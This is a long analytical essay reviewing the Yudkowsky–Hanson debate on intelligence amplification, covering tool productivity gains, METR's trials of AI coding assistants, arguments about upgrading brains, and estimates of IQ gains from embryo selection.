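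He illustrated the effect of this mistake with the typewriter. Suppose Engelbart expects easier cutting and pasting to make a writer 20 percent more productive, but overestimates tenfold how much of the work of writing is struggling with the typewriter. The real gain is then about 2 percent.

For a perfect word processor to increase a writer's output by 20 percent, the typewriter must waste a sixth of the writer's time, since doing the same work in five sixths of the time means doing 1.2 times as much. If the typewriter wastes only a sixtieth, eliminating that waste increases output by 1.7 percent. Improving the word processor further won't help, because the remaining time goes into thinking of good sentences and arguments.

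Yudkowsky also thought Engelbart had designed for people like himself. Engelbart pictured a user trained to work with the computer at every step, but few people work that way, and no software could turn an average user into an Engelbart. *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013) quotes the computer scientist Alan Kay making a similar point, that Engelbart was trying to make a violin and most people don't want to learn the violin. Yudkowsky thought organizations waste good tools too. His example was the shutdown menu in Windows Vista. Forty-three people at Microsoft had input on it for over a year, and the results were unimpressive.

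Even a brilliant team with excellent tools gets most of its ideas from outside. Suppose a company uses 100 new ideas a year and produces one of them itself. If its private tools make its own researchers 50 percent more productive, it will have 100.5 ideas, a gain of 0.5 percent. Yudkowsky thought a gain that small would be too small to notice, since corporations and universities routinely hinder their scientists enough to waste more than 10 percent of their potential.

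Compounding doesn't help the company much. Yudkowsky supposed that a 50 percent gain in productivity leads to a further 10 percent gain and then a further 1 percent. The company ends up about 67 percent more productive, but if the rest of the world has a thousand times as many brains, the company still does less than 0.2 percent of the world's work.

The 0.5 percent figure explains why no single company would pull ahead, but it is not an argument against compounding across a whole economy. If the company sells its tool to everyone, the 50 percent applies to all 100 ideas. The 2 percent figure would weaken the loop everywhere, but it depends on a factor of ten that Yudkowsky chose for the sake of argument. He concluded that *k*, the further improvement that each improvement causes, was far below 1. Dividing by ten brings *k* below 1 only if it started below 10, which is probably true of word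 processors, but he did not show it.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart had achieved much of what he set out to do, since the computer mouse did spread around the world, though slowly and as part of ordinary economic growth. Yudkowsky thought the result would be different if the tool "was itself a mind" and could take over more and more of the intellectual work that outsiders had been doing. This was his answer to Hanson's question about AI. An AI does differ from a mouse in this way, but the difference doesn't show how large the returns would be.

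### Which gains count

The day before, Yudkowsky had suggested that a computer gives people a 10 percent advantage at various problems. Hanson asked whether he really thought an office worker with modern computers was only 10 percent more productive than one with the tools of 1950, "Even at the task of creating better computer tools?"

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant 10 percent as a generous estimate of how much computers improve intelligence, and that people with computers are obviously far better at some tasks. He was interested only in "reinvestable" improvement, which goes into building better tools for making tools, and he said office work did not qualify. He also doubted that computer science would be very far behind without the mouse, since some programmers still preferred Emacs, an old text editor that works without one.

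The distinction is right. If software lets a clerk process twice as many invoices, that doesn't mean anyone will write better invoice software, although a richer economy can pay for more research. But the reply doesn't properly address the second half of Hanson's question. Compilers, circuit simulators and chip-design software are much better examples than the mouse of tools for making computers, and nobody could lay out a chip with billions of transistors by hand. Yudkowsky himself wrote on 27 November that people routinely use computer tools to create computer tools, and that some of these uses come close to being repeatable. The gain since 1950 in the work that can be reinvested must be far more than 10 percent.

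Large gains of this kind still didn't produce an explosion. Chips became harder to design as the design tools improved, and the industry employed more and more engineers. So Hanson was probably right about the size of the gains, and Yudkowsky was right that they did not let one team get far ahead of everyone else.

### Programmers with AI assistants

Engelbart wanted to start with programmers because they could use their gains to make further gains. Researchers have also tested AI assistants, which can write and revise a program on request, more carefully on programmers than on anyone else.

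The early results were encouraging. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites an experiment in which developers using the assistant GitHub Copilot finished a task 55.8 percent faster than those without it, and a trial with 4,867 developers at several companies that found an average gain of 26 percent. Most of that gain went to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. The pattern is similar in customer support, where AI made workers 14 to 15 percent more productive, and novices 34 percent, according to research that *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reviews. So AI alone has already given some office workers more than Yudkowsky's 10 percent, though answering customers' questions is not reinvestable work.

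These trials have weaknesses. In the Copilot experiment, everyone wrote the same basic web server, and such models learn from a lot of similar code. Company trials often count pieces of code, and an assistant can raise that count by writing longer programs or splitting one change into several.

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, tried to avoid both problems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced developers who had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task.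 When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they completed 246 tasks that took about two hours each.

The table shows how working time changed when AI was allowed, so a negative number means AI saved time. It includes a second METR experiment, which began in August 2025.

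| | Change in time per task | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| **Measured, early 2025** | **+19%** | +2% to +39% |
| **Measured from August 2025, returning developers** | **−18%** | −38% to +9% |
| **Measured from August 2025, new developers** | **−4%** | −15% to +9% |

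A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took 119 minutes with it in early 2025, though the developers believed afterward that it had taken 80. Screen recordings show that with AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions to the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, and they complained that the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of their own projects.

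This looks a lot like Yudkowsky's typewriter. Writing code was only part of the job, and much of the rest was understanding a huge program, which the developers did in their heads. But the trial was small, and Becker and colleagues warned that AI might help a great deal on new or unfamiliar projects. They also thought better models could soon produce a speedup even in this setting.

The second experiment suggests that this had started to happen. METR (2026) published its results in February, from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the original trial, where they were slower with AI, and this time they appeared to be faster. However, both new confidence intervals include zero, and the experiment was missing many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, which better statistics can't fix. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their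 work without AI, especially as the pay had dropped to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent said they were holding back some tasks for this reason, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but called the data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger.

TFD (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found an overall speedup of 6 percent. The speedup was 12 percent on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who benefited most. These figures are still far below what enthusiastic users report, but they come from tasks that the developers were willing to risk doing without AI.

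### Faster work and more valuable work

A developer can work much faster without accomplishing much more. For example, AI might build an interactive display of a researcher's data in minutes instead of days, but the researcher might never have bothered to make one without AI. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value in a survey published in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times across three differently worded questions. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

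These are opinions, from a group that could easily overestimate. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. The developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

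Work can also pile up at the next stage. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros. By May 2026 individual developers were getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. A company loses some of the benefit of faster programming if its best engineers have to spend their time checking the results.

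Overall, the evidence suggests that AI assistants now make many programmers moderately more productive, though the size of the gain is very uncertain. AI has improved considerably since these researchers collected their data, so their estimates are probably too low for the newest tools.

### Creative work

Yudkowsky granted that Engelbart's tools made typing easier, but not that they helped anyone have ideas, because "the hard creative labor happens in the shower". He thought that turning an average user into an Engelbart would probably require rewiring the brain directly, because nothing a person could see, hear or do at a computer would be enough.

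AI assistants do some of the work that he thought interfaces could not help with, though they don't rewire anyone's brain. A current system can propose a design, find the flaw in an argument or suggest an experiment, much as Joe's clerk was supposed to, and AI agents now do some research unaided. A user of average ability can therefore produce work that used to require a better mind.

None of these trials shows how much AI assistants add to human creativity. METR timed people fixing bugs and adding features to existing software, and its survey asked them to judge the value of their own work. The larger gains for novices suggest that an assistant can make up for missing skill. But progress on the tools themselves depends heavily on the most capable people, who gained the least in the early trials.

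Yudkowsky's exception for a tool that is itself a mind covers much of this. His argument was about tools that leave the thinking to the user, and it still explains well why word processors and mice had a limited effect. It also implies a limit on how much a person can gain from working with AI. If people have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, for instance because they insist on checking it, the whole job can never go more than ten times as fast, however good the AI becomes. Removing that limit means handing over the last tenth as well, and the loop would then consist of AI improving AI, with no augmented person in it.

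## The 2009 argument that brains resist upgrading

Increasing intelligence beyond what better tools can offer requires changing the brain itself. In "Growing Up is Hard", posted on 4 January 2009, Yudkowsky argued that such changes are likely to break something. He still considered himself a transhumanist, someone who wants people to overcome their biological limits, and still thought becoming smarter was a good goal. But he was annoyed with people who wanted to be a hundred times as smart and treated that as only a matter of scaling up, and with people who asked why nobody just augmented humans instead of building AI.

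His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Each part of the brain evolved alongside the other parts, so it works properly only if they behave much as they do now.
2. Natural selection makes a brain robust against conditions that its ancestors met. Sometimes the same solution also covers a new condition, but often it doesn't.
3. Improving one part changes the conditions in which all the others work, and may take them outside that range.
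4. Even if the brain tolerates the first change, it may have less tolerance left for the next one, so the risk rises each time.
5. Evolution doesn't plan ahead, so it has not prepared the brain for a series of upgrades.
6. Going far beyond human intelligence therefore means adjusting many parts together, and knowing beforehand how each adjustment will affect the rest.

The first two steps are fairly ordinary biology. The fourth step matters most, and Yudkowsky supported it only with questions, such as whether the sixth change might use up the brain's robustness.

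The table uses invented numbers to compare six changes that each have a 90 percent chance of success with six whose odds get worse as they go on. In both cases, a single failure ruins the whole attempt.

| Change | All succeed so far, at 90% each | Odds of this change, if they fall | All succeed so far, with falling odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 86% |
| 3 | 73% | 80% | 68% |
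| 4 | 66% | 70% | 48% |
| 5 | 59% | 55% | 26% |
| 6 | 53% | 40% | 11% |

After two changes, the person with falling odds is ahead. Good early results would therefore be a poor guide to the fifth or sixth change.

The table assumes that failure is final. If researchers could undo a failed change without lasting harm and try another version with the same odds, each change would take 1/*p* attempts on average, where *p* is its chance of success. Even with the falling odds, all six would take only about nine attempts. Researchers might also learn from each attempt, which could improve the odds. So the argument is much stronger against surgery than against a drug that people can stop taking.

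### Williams syndrome

Yudkowsky's main example, Williams syndrome, came from *The Symbolic Species*, a book by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. People with the syndrome are missing a short stretch of one copy of chromosome 7. They tend to be extremely sociable, and as children show little fear of strangers. Most have an intellectual disability and particular trouble with shapes and space, but they can be fluent and expressive talkers.

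Deacon thought that some traits of Williams syndrome come from a frontal cortex that is too large in proportion to the rest of the brain, because the back of the brain has shrunk and not because the frontal cortex has grown. On this account, signals from the frontal cortex that direct attention to words and people overpower weaker signals from elsewhere, and verbal ability gets most of the practice. Deacon had also persuaded Yudkowsky that a relatively larger frontal cortex was very important in human evolution. Yudkowsky used Williams syndrome to warn against assuming that enlarging the frontal cortex further would make people smarter still.

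Brain scans support part of this account. People with the syndrome have smaller brains, and the areas that handle space are among the most affected. But explaining the syndrome by the brain's proportions now looks too simple. The deletion removes more than twenty genes, which affect the heart and blood vessels as well as the brain. When geneticists deleted one of these genes, *Gtf2i*, from certain neurons in the forebrains of mice, the mice became unusually sociable and had less insulation around their nerve fibres. People with an extra copy of this stretch of chromosome often have speech problems and social anxiety. The number of copies of these genes evidently matters, apart from any effect on the relative size of the frontal cortex. Deacon's starting point is also disputed, because some comparisons find that human frontal lobes are about as large as expected for an ape with a brain our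 size.

Yudkowsky also overrated the verbal abilities of people with the syndrome. He wrote that they often speak early, but they usually start speaking late. A reader pointed out that they make characteristic grammatical errors and impress bystanders by picking up a few foreign words and fitting them into the grammar of their own language. Language is a strength for them mainly compared with their other abilities.

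Williams syndrome is still a good example of how one biological change can alter personality and several abilities at once. But it is caused by the loss of twenty-odd genes, which is damage, so it is weak evidence about whether a carefully enlarged frontal cortex would work.

### How easily brains go wrong

His other example was psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, as in schizophrenia. The leading hypotheses he found were that it comes from too much dopamine in one place or too little glutamate in another. He concluded that an imbalance too subtle for researchers to pin down could cause psychosis, and that the brain therefore works only within a very narrow range.

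Both hypotheses have survived. Drugs that raise dopamine, or that block one of the main receptors for glutamate, can produce psychotic symptoms in healthy people, and most antipsychotic drugs block a dopamine receptor. On average, people with schizophrenia also produce more dopamine in part of the brain, though many fall within the normal range. But an imbalance that is hard to find could still be large. It may involve many circuits, and too much dopamine may be a late step in a process that began years earlier. Hundreds of genetic variants affect the risk of schizophrenia, and so do complications before birth and heavy cannabis use.

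Yudkowsky was right that the brain can fail badly outside its usual range, but he exaggerated in calling that range "very narrow". Fewer than one person in a hundred ever develops schizophrenia, and very few people become psychotic when they drink, run a fever or go without sleep. Stimulants raise dopamine too, yet they cause psychosis in only a small fraction of the people who take them as prescribed.

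One reader objected on these lines, quoting the biologist Hiroaki Kitano's view that robustness is a fundamental characteristic of biological systems. The reader added that this doesn't make enhancement easy, because a system that resists failure also resists deliberate changes. For example, the brain adapts to regular caffeine, and the benefit shrinks. An upgrade can therefore fail because the brain cancels it out, which is much less dangerous than an upgrade that fails by breaking the brain.

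### Changing oneself without noticing

Yudkowsky described two ways to become far smarter. In one, a friendly AI plans the changes. It works out how a person's neurons produce thoughts, predicts the effects of each change, and adjusts everything that depends on the part it is improving. It proceeds gradually so that the result is still the same person.

He expected such an AI to be able to upgrade itself a billion times in a row, using proofs that each upgrade was correct. He wanted proofs and not just good odds because, for a billion upgrades to have even a 50 percent chance of all succeeding, each one would have to fail less than about seven times in ten billion. A reader doubted that such guarantees were possible, since mathematicians have proved that no general method can predict what every program will do. Yudkowsky answered that programmers can still choose programs they do understand,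 just as anyone can know that 2 + 3 = 5. The reader accepted this for a single component, but asked how a proof about a component could show that the whole system would work better in an unpredictable world. Engineers still have no such proofs for the neural networks in use today.

In the other way, people modify themselves without fully understanding what they are doing. Yudkowsky seems to have meant digital minds, because he imagined people restoring themselves from backups after a bad change. He called this being "murdered", though a reader thought it was more like losing a day. The people modifying themselves would be racing to become smart enough to do it safely before their brains became too fragile for any further change. Some kinds of madness might take so long to appear that a test copy would seem fine.

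In 2006 he had worried that a human being's values might not survive an upgrade. In 2009 he added that people might not notice if their goals shifted only a little at a time, because they would judge the change with the mind it had altered.

One reader replied that people's goals change throughout life anyway, and that they are usually glad afterwards. But this proves little, because, as another reader observed, someone who deleted their own intelligence wouldn't regret it either. A third had taken the antidepressant Lexapro and found that it improved their mood and energy but also made them prone to pointless arguments. They thought they wouldn't have noticed this if they had been less introspective. This is only one person's impression, but it illustrates the problem well.

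Yudkowsky left out a safeguard that living people have. Friends and colleagues who haven't changed may notice when someone becomes callous or reckless. This works best when enhancements are modest and few people have them. It works badly if the person is clever enough to hide the change, or if everyone is changing in the same way.

Yudkowsky didn't present AI as the safe choice. He thought human upgrading had some chance of succeeding by trial and error, while AI required extremely precise knowledge. He expected a malfunctioning AI to kill everyone, and thought that upgraded humans might become "insane gods" who ruled over everyone else forever. He apologized for dismissing such a large dilemma in three paragraphs, and said that all of this was prediction rather than observation. The comparison is also somewhat lopsided, because planned upgrades require someone to have already built a friendly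 superintelligent AI, so they aren't an alternative to building one.

### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

Yudkowsky cited Nick Bostrom as a transhumanist who did not expect enhancement to be easy. Bostrom and Sandberg had turned the idea behind Algernon's Law into a practical test. They define an enhancement as anything that makes part of a person work better than it does in its normal healthy state, or adds a new ability. Their "evolutionary optimality challenge" is to explain why people have not already evolved a proposed enhancement. They describe three kinds of answer that would justify going ahead, and these overlap with the loopholes Yudkowsky had listed in 1996.

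**Changed trade-offs.** Evolution balanced one benefit against another for life on the savannah, and the best balance may be different today because people have new resources or face new demands. One of Bostrom and Sandberg's examples is attention. Noticing movement at the edge of one's vision used to be a matter of survival, while concentrating on abstract problems for hours was rarely useful.

Even when desk work has clearly come to matter more than spotting danger, people can shift the brain too far towards focus, as a small model shows. Let *x* be a setting of the brain that runs from −1 (alert to everything) to 1 (absorbed in a single task). Suppose that the loss on desk work is (*x* − 1)² and the loss on spotting danger is (*x* + 1)². If both matter equally, the total loss is smallest at *x* = 0. If desk work comes to matter three times as much, the best setting moves to 0.5, and moving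 there reduces the total loss from 4 to 3. Someone who went all the way to 1 would have a loss of 4 again, the same as if they had stayed at 0.

**Ends that differ from evolution's.** Most people consider contraception an obvious improvement, though it is a disaster by evolution's standard. A drug that made people more compassionate might be another example. A compassionate person may spare an enemy who later returns, which is bad for that person's genes but may be very good for everyone else. This answer requires some idea of how the change would harm reproduction. If nobody can identify the harm, it may turn out to be something people care about too.

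**Designs evolution could not reach.** No animal can grow a silicon chip, and evolution gets stuck wherever every small change makes things worse. In the LessWrong discussion *Humans shouldn't make themselves smarter*, a reader joked about researchers who climb a 95-metre hill in Florida, see that every direction leads down, and announce that they have climbed the tallest mountain in the world. The appendix may be an example. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that people might be better off without one, but that evolution can't shrink it away in stages because a smaller appendix is more prone to infection. Evolution is also slow. A mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1 percent takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one person in ten thousand to half the population.

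This last kind of answer is easy to misuse. Evolution couldn't make a memory chip, but it could perhaps have produced a better memory out of neurons, and someone proposing the chip still has to explain why evolution didn't do that. However, a change that is easy for a surgeon isn't necessarily easy for a mutation. *Subject X17′s Surgery*, a LessWrong post about one of Yudkowsky's short stories, mentions operations that no gene could perform, because they depend on the exact shape of one adult's brain or use a material the body can't make. Yudkowsky's 1996 version of the argument is weak here because it treated a simple operation as if it were a simple mutation. By 2009 he preferred to call Algernon's Law a principle, or just to refer people to Bostrom.

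In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) argue that a good answer to the challenge removes one reason for pessimism about an enhancement, which can still fail for other reasons. They treat the lack of a good answer as a reason for great caution but not a prohibition, since trials may show that something works before anyone understands why. As an example of a hidden drawback, they mention the "Doogie" mice, which geneticists engineered to have better memories and which were also more sensitive to pain.

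They also reply to the charge, which they associate with Powell and Buchanan, that the test assumes evolution has made us optimal. They argue that overestimating evolution is safe here, because if an enhancement passes even when evolution is given too much credit, we can be more confident in it. This is correct, but overestimating evolution will also make some good enhancements look suspicious.

Newspapers have overstated the argument. In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig published a paper on why people are not smarter already, and The Globe and Mail's *Is this as smart as we get?* relayed a report that any increase in thinking ability was likely to come with problems. When a participant in the LessWrong discussion wrote to the paper's main author, the author replied that enhancement is possible but that people need to understand the constraints, and thought this was quite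 similar to Bostrom's position.

### Acetylcholine, energy and larger heads

Acetylcholine is a chemical signal that the brain uses in memory and attention. Some drugs increase it, and Yudkowsky repeated Bostrom's question of why the brain doesn't make more. None of the three answers fits very well. The brain already makes acetylcholine, so evolution could presumably have increased the supply. A good memory was useful to our ancestors as well as to us. A reader suggested that making more once required too many resources, which is possible, but the reader had no evidence.

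Research on sleep offers a better explanation. Acetylcholine helps a waking brain take in new information, but its level falls during deep sleep, when the brain strengthens memories of the day. When researchers used a drug to keep the level high in sleeping volunteers, the volunteers remembered fewer of the word pairs they had learned that evening. A permanent increase would therefore harm something people care about, as the test predicts. A drug that wore off before bedtime might avoid this harm.

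Higher energy use is a much better candidate for an upgrade. The brain takes about 20 percent of the body's energy, so doubling its use would require about 400 extra calories a day for someone who eats 2,000. That would have been a serious burden for a hunter-gatherer, but today a large sandwich would supply them. Bostrom and colleagues think many people would accept this tradeoff, but nobody knows how to turn the extra calories into better thinking.

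Larger heads at birth also pass Bostrom and Sandberg's test. The birth canal, which Yudkowsky had mentioned in the 1990s, used to limit head size, and so did food, because a newborn's brain uses about 60 percent of the baby's energy. Caesarean sections and plentiful food have relaxed both limits. Bostrom and Sandberg would therefore approve of an intervention that moderately increased brain growth before birth, if anyone found one. Yudkowsky's argument still applies, though, because the extra growth might upset the balance between the brain's parts. Unusually large heads are more common among autistic children than among others, which at least suggests that faster growth is not always a simple gain.

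The independent researcher Gwern Branwen later reviewed the evolutionary argument and mostly accepted it as an explanation of why so few drugs and supplements make healthy people noticeably smarter. Branwen noted that very large nutrition studies have found nothing with a major effect on intelligence since iron and iodine. Those two fit the theory because they correct a deficiency rather than raise a healthy brain above its normal level. A critic answered that companies mostly test drugs on people who are ill because that is more profitable. This is a fair point about new drugs, but it applies less to common nutrients, which researchers have studied in enormous numbers of healthy people.

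### Enlarging everything together

In the comments on "Growing Up is Hard", Hanson suggested avoiding the problem of balance by changing all the parts equally. He thought it was pretty obvious that a brain would still work if every part ran faster in the same proportion. Adding neurons everywhere in proportion was also a good bet, and people could then experiment with the relative sizes of the parts. Evolution had limits on speed and size, so the absence of these changes in evolved brains is no evidence that they would fail.

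Another reader said Hanson seemed to be thinking of brains already copied into a computer. For speed this must be right, because nobody can make living neurons run much faster. But even a copied brain has to keep time with the outside world. If it learns to connect two events only when they occur within a second of each other, running it ten times faster shrinks that window to a tenth of a second of outside time. An uploaded person might adapt, or might live in a simulated world that ran equally fast.

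Even enlarging every part of a brain equally changes some of its proportions. Suppose a brain gets twice as many neurons. If each neuron still connects to the same share of the others, the number of connections quadruples, and the wiring needs far more room. If each neuron keeps the same number of connections, it connects to only half as large a share of the others. But healthy adults differ considerably in brain size, so moderate enlargement is probably safe.

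AI developers have since done something similar with neural networks, which have become much more capable as they have grown. They generally train each larger network from scratch, so its parts adapt to one another as they form. A brain that was larger from the embryo onward would share this advantage, but tissue surgically added to an adult brain would have to fit in with circuits that had already formed.

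Yudkowsky's claim that the parts of the brain work only as they are is therefore too strong. A reader pointed out that evolution tends to produce separable parts, which is one reason kidney transplants work. Brain regions are less separable than kidneys, but they are adaptable. When geneticists gave mice a human light-sensitive pigment, some of the mice learned to distinguish colours that mice normally can't tell apart, so their brains could use a signal they had not evolved to handle. This is encouraging, though adding one signal is a much smaller change than altering how the brain reasons many times over.

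### Variants that people already carry

One reader of the 2009 post proposed an approach that avoids most of these difficulties. The reader wrote that even if nobody could design a brain better than any natural one, researchers could use statistics to find which existing gene combinations usually go with high intelligence, and parents could choose those for their children. Each variant would already be present in many healthy people and would have undergone natural selection alongside a huge variety of other genes.

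The question remains why the good variants haven't spread to everyone. If each one has only a tiny effect, natural selection favors it only weakly, and 230,000 years may not be enough for it to spread. Intelligence may also have helped reproduction less than people assume. Bostrom and Sandberg note that in many modern societies, people with higher IQs have fewer children.

In *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), the biologist PZ Myers attacked a more ambitious version of the plan, which was to find every gene involved in intelligence and turn each one up to its maximum. *Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016) quotes his analogy at length. In it, a novice designer who cares only about speed learns that nearly every part of a car affects it, and decides that making a fast car is just a matter of adjusting each part. The physicist Stephen Hsu had estimated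 that 10,000 genes contribute to IQ. Myers noted that this is half of all human genes and asked whether some of them might have other functions.

How serious this is depends on how far someone goes. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are 10,000 variants with equal effects, and that half of all copies in the population are favourable. Everyone has two copies at each place, so an average person has 10,000 favourable copies out of 20,000. The standard deviation is √(20,000 × ½ × ½), or about 71. Someone two standard deviations above the average has only about 141 more favourable copies, which is less than 1 percent of the total, and many such people are healthy. Someone with every favourable copy would be about 141 standard deviations above the average, far beyond anyone who has ever lived.

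Choosing among a couple's embryos stays well within the tested range. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the maximum gain from picking the best of ten embryos at 9 IQ points. Myers's objection is weak here, because the parents could have had the chosen child anyway, but it is much stronger against changing thousands of variants at once.

Yudkowsky's argument and Bostrom and Sandberg's test can also lead to different conclusions, because they concern different risks. The test is about why evolution didn't make an improvement, while Yudkowsky worried about whether the rest of the brain would tolerate it. An electronic implant that did part of a person's reasoning could easily pass the test, since evolution can't make electronics, but the brain might not tolerate something so unlike anything it has had to work with.

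| Enhancement | Why evolution might not have done it | How well the rest of the brain is likely to cope |
|---|---|---|
| More acetylcholine | It probably could have, so a hidden cost is likely | Fairly well at modest doses, and the user can stop |
| More energy for the brain | Food was scarce | Unknown, since there is no method yet |
| Moderately larger brain at birth | Birth was dangerous and food was scarce | Probably well, if the parts stay in proportion |
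| Choosing among embryos | Selection on each variant is weak and slow | As well as in any other child |
| Changing thousands of variants at once | Selection on each variant is weak and slow | Unknown far beyond the natural range |
| An implant that does some of the reasoning | It can't make electronics | Unknown |

The argument applies mainly to a long series of new and irreversible changes that would carry someone far past the most intelligent people who have ever lived. That was what people meant in 2009 when they asked to be a hundred times as smart. The argument doesn't apply to better tools, education or nutrition, and it barely applies to embryo selection. It is a reason to test drugs carefully, but not to expect that none will work. Producing many more people near the top of the existing human range is a much more modest plan, and nothing in "Growing Up is Hard" shows that it would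 fail.

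## Estimates since 2014 of how much genetics and implants could add

Choosing among embryos is the mildest way to change a brain, and its effects are the easiest to estimate. Shulman and Bostrom made the first careful estimate in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They concluded that embryo selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years. They thought that making eggs and sperm from stem cells could amplify those effects and allow very large changes.

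Doctors already select embryos to avoid diseases caused by a single gene. During in vitro fertilization (IVF), they fertilize several eggs outside the body, and a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo. Thousands of genetic variants each affect intelligence slightly, so to select for it, the laboratory adds up their effects into a prediction called a polygenic score. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

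### The gain from choosing the best embryo

Siblings inherit different selections of their parents' genes, so their genetic potential for intelligence varies around a family average. Let *s* be the standard deviation of this variation, and write one embryo's potential as the family average plus *sz*, where *z* is a random draw from a standard normal curve. Let *x* be the embryo's polygenic score, rescaled so that it also follows a standard normal curve among siblings, and let *r* be the correlation between *x* and *z*. Then

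*z* = *rx* + error,

where the error averages zero whatever the score is. The parents choose the embryo with the highest *x*. If *i*(*n*) is the average value of the highest of *n* standard normal draws, the chosen embryo's *z* is on average *r* × *i*(*n*). Its expected advantage over a sibling picked at random is therefore

gain = *i*(*n*) × *r* × *s*.

Shulman and Bostrom set *s* at 7.5 IQ points, which follows from assuming that genes whose effects add up account for half of the variance in IQ. The total variance is 15², or 225. Half of that is genetic, and half of the genetic part is variation between siblings, which leaves about 56, and the square root of that is 7.5. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, calls 7.5 conservative because the plausible range is 7 to 11.

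For ten embryos, *i*(*n*) is about 1.54, so perfect prediction would gain 11.5 points. If *r* is 0.4, the gain is 4.6.

| Embryos | *i*(*n*) | Gain with perfect prediction | Gain with *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 9.7 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the gain than the one before. Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, while doubling the accuracy of the genetic score always doubles it.

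### How well scores predict differences between siblings

In 2014 the best genetic predictors explained only 1 or 2 percent of the variation in intelligence, according to *SRG 4*, a guide written that year for an online group reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Scores are now several times more accurate, but some of that accuracy doesn't help in choosing embryos. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that a score can pick up ancestry or family circumstances that go with doing well for social reasons. Embryos from the same couple don't differ in these respects, so the score has to work when researchers compare siblings. *What do polygenic scores really predict*, from King's College London, defends combining differences between and within families for most purposes, but agrees that only differences within families count for embryo selection.

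Researchers usually report a different number from *r*. This number, *b*, is how many standard deviations of measured intelligence go with one standard deviation of the score across the whole population. While *r* measures how well the score predicts genetic differences alone, *b* measures how well it predicts test results, which also depend on upbringing and luck. Scores vary less among siblings than among strangers, by a factor of √2, so *r* × *s* equals *b* × 15/√2, or about 10.6*b*. A published *b* of 0.4 therefore implies a gain of 6.5 points from ten embryos, not the 4.6 points that would result from mistaking *b* for *r*.

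*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) applied the best genetic scores of the time, which explained about 4 percent of the variation in IQ, to simulated embryos. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 3 points, and choosing the best of five, a typical number for one round of IVF, gained about 2.5. With a much better score, one that explained 15 percent of the variation, an average couple choosing from ten embryos would have a child with an expected IQ of 106. But the 95 percent interval would run from 88 to 125, and the child would have about a one in four chance of being below average. In 28 large families with grown children, the child with the highest score for height usually wasn't the tallest.

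The highest figure now comes from Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening. Its researchers tested their score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They found a *b* of 0.36 between siblings, a little lower than the 0.41 across the population. The intelligence test had just 13 questions, and a noisy test makes any predictor look less accurate than it is. The test's reliability was about 0.61, and the standard correction, dividing by the square root of the reliability, raises 0.36 to 0.46. A sample of 736 pairs of American children gave 0.41 after a similar correction, and the two samples together give 0.45.

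With 0.45, the formula above gives a gain of about 7.3 points from ten embryos. The company's online calculator shows a similar gain, about 7 points, according to a reader's comment at Aporia, an online magazine.

Herasight's researchers own shares in the company and have not disclosed exactly how they build the score. They published the results in a journal, but one of the three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper unless they revealed the method. The editor acknowledged that outsiders can't verify the score's overall accuracy. The small drop between strangers and siblings is easier to trust, because the researchers also found it with a score built from public data. The score works less well for people whose ancestors were not European, and among African American children its effect was about two thirds as large.

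In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay in The Infinitesimal, the statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev argues that even the best possible score of this kind would achieve little. Comparisons of siblings suggest that common variants explain about 14 percent of the variation in IQ, which would limit the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 6 points. Gusev points out that when one person takes an IQ test twice in a month, the two results differ by 8 points on average. This is a good reason for a single couple not to expect a visible difference, but the gain would still be real, and an average difference of 6 points across thousands of children would be easy to detect.

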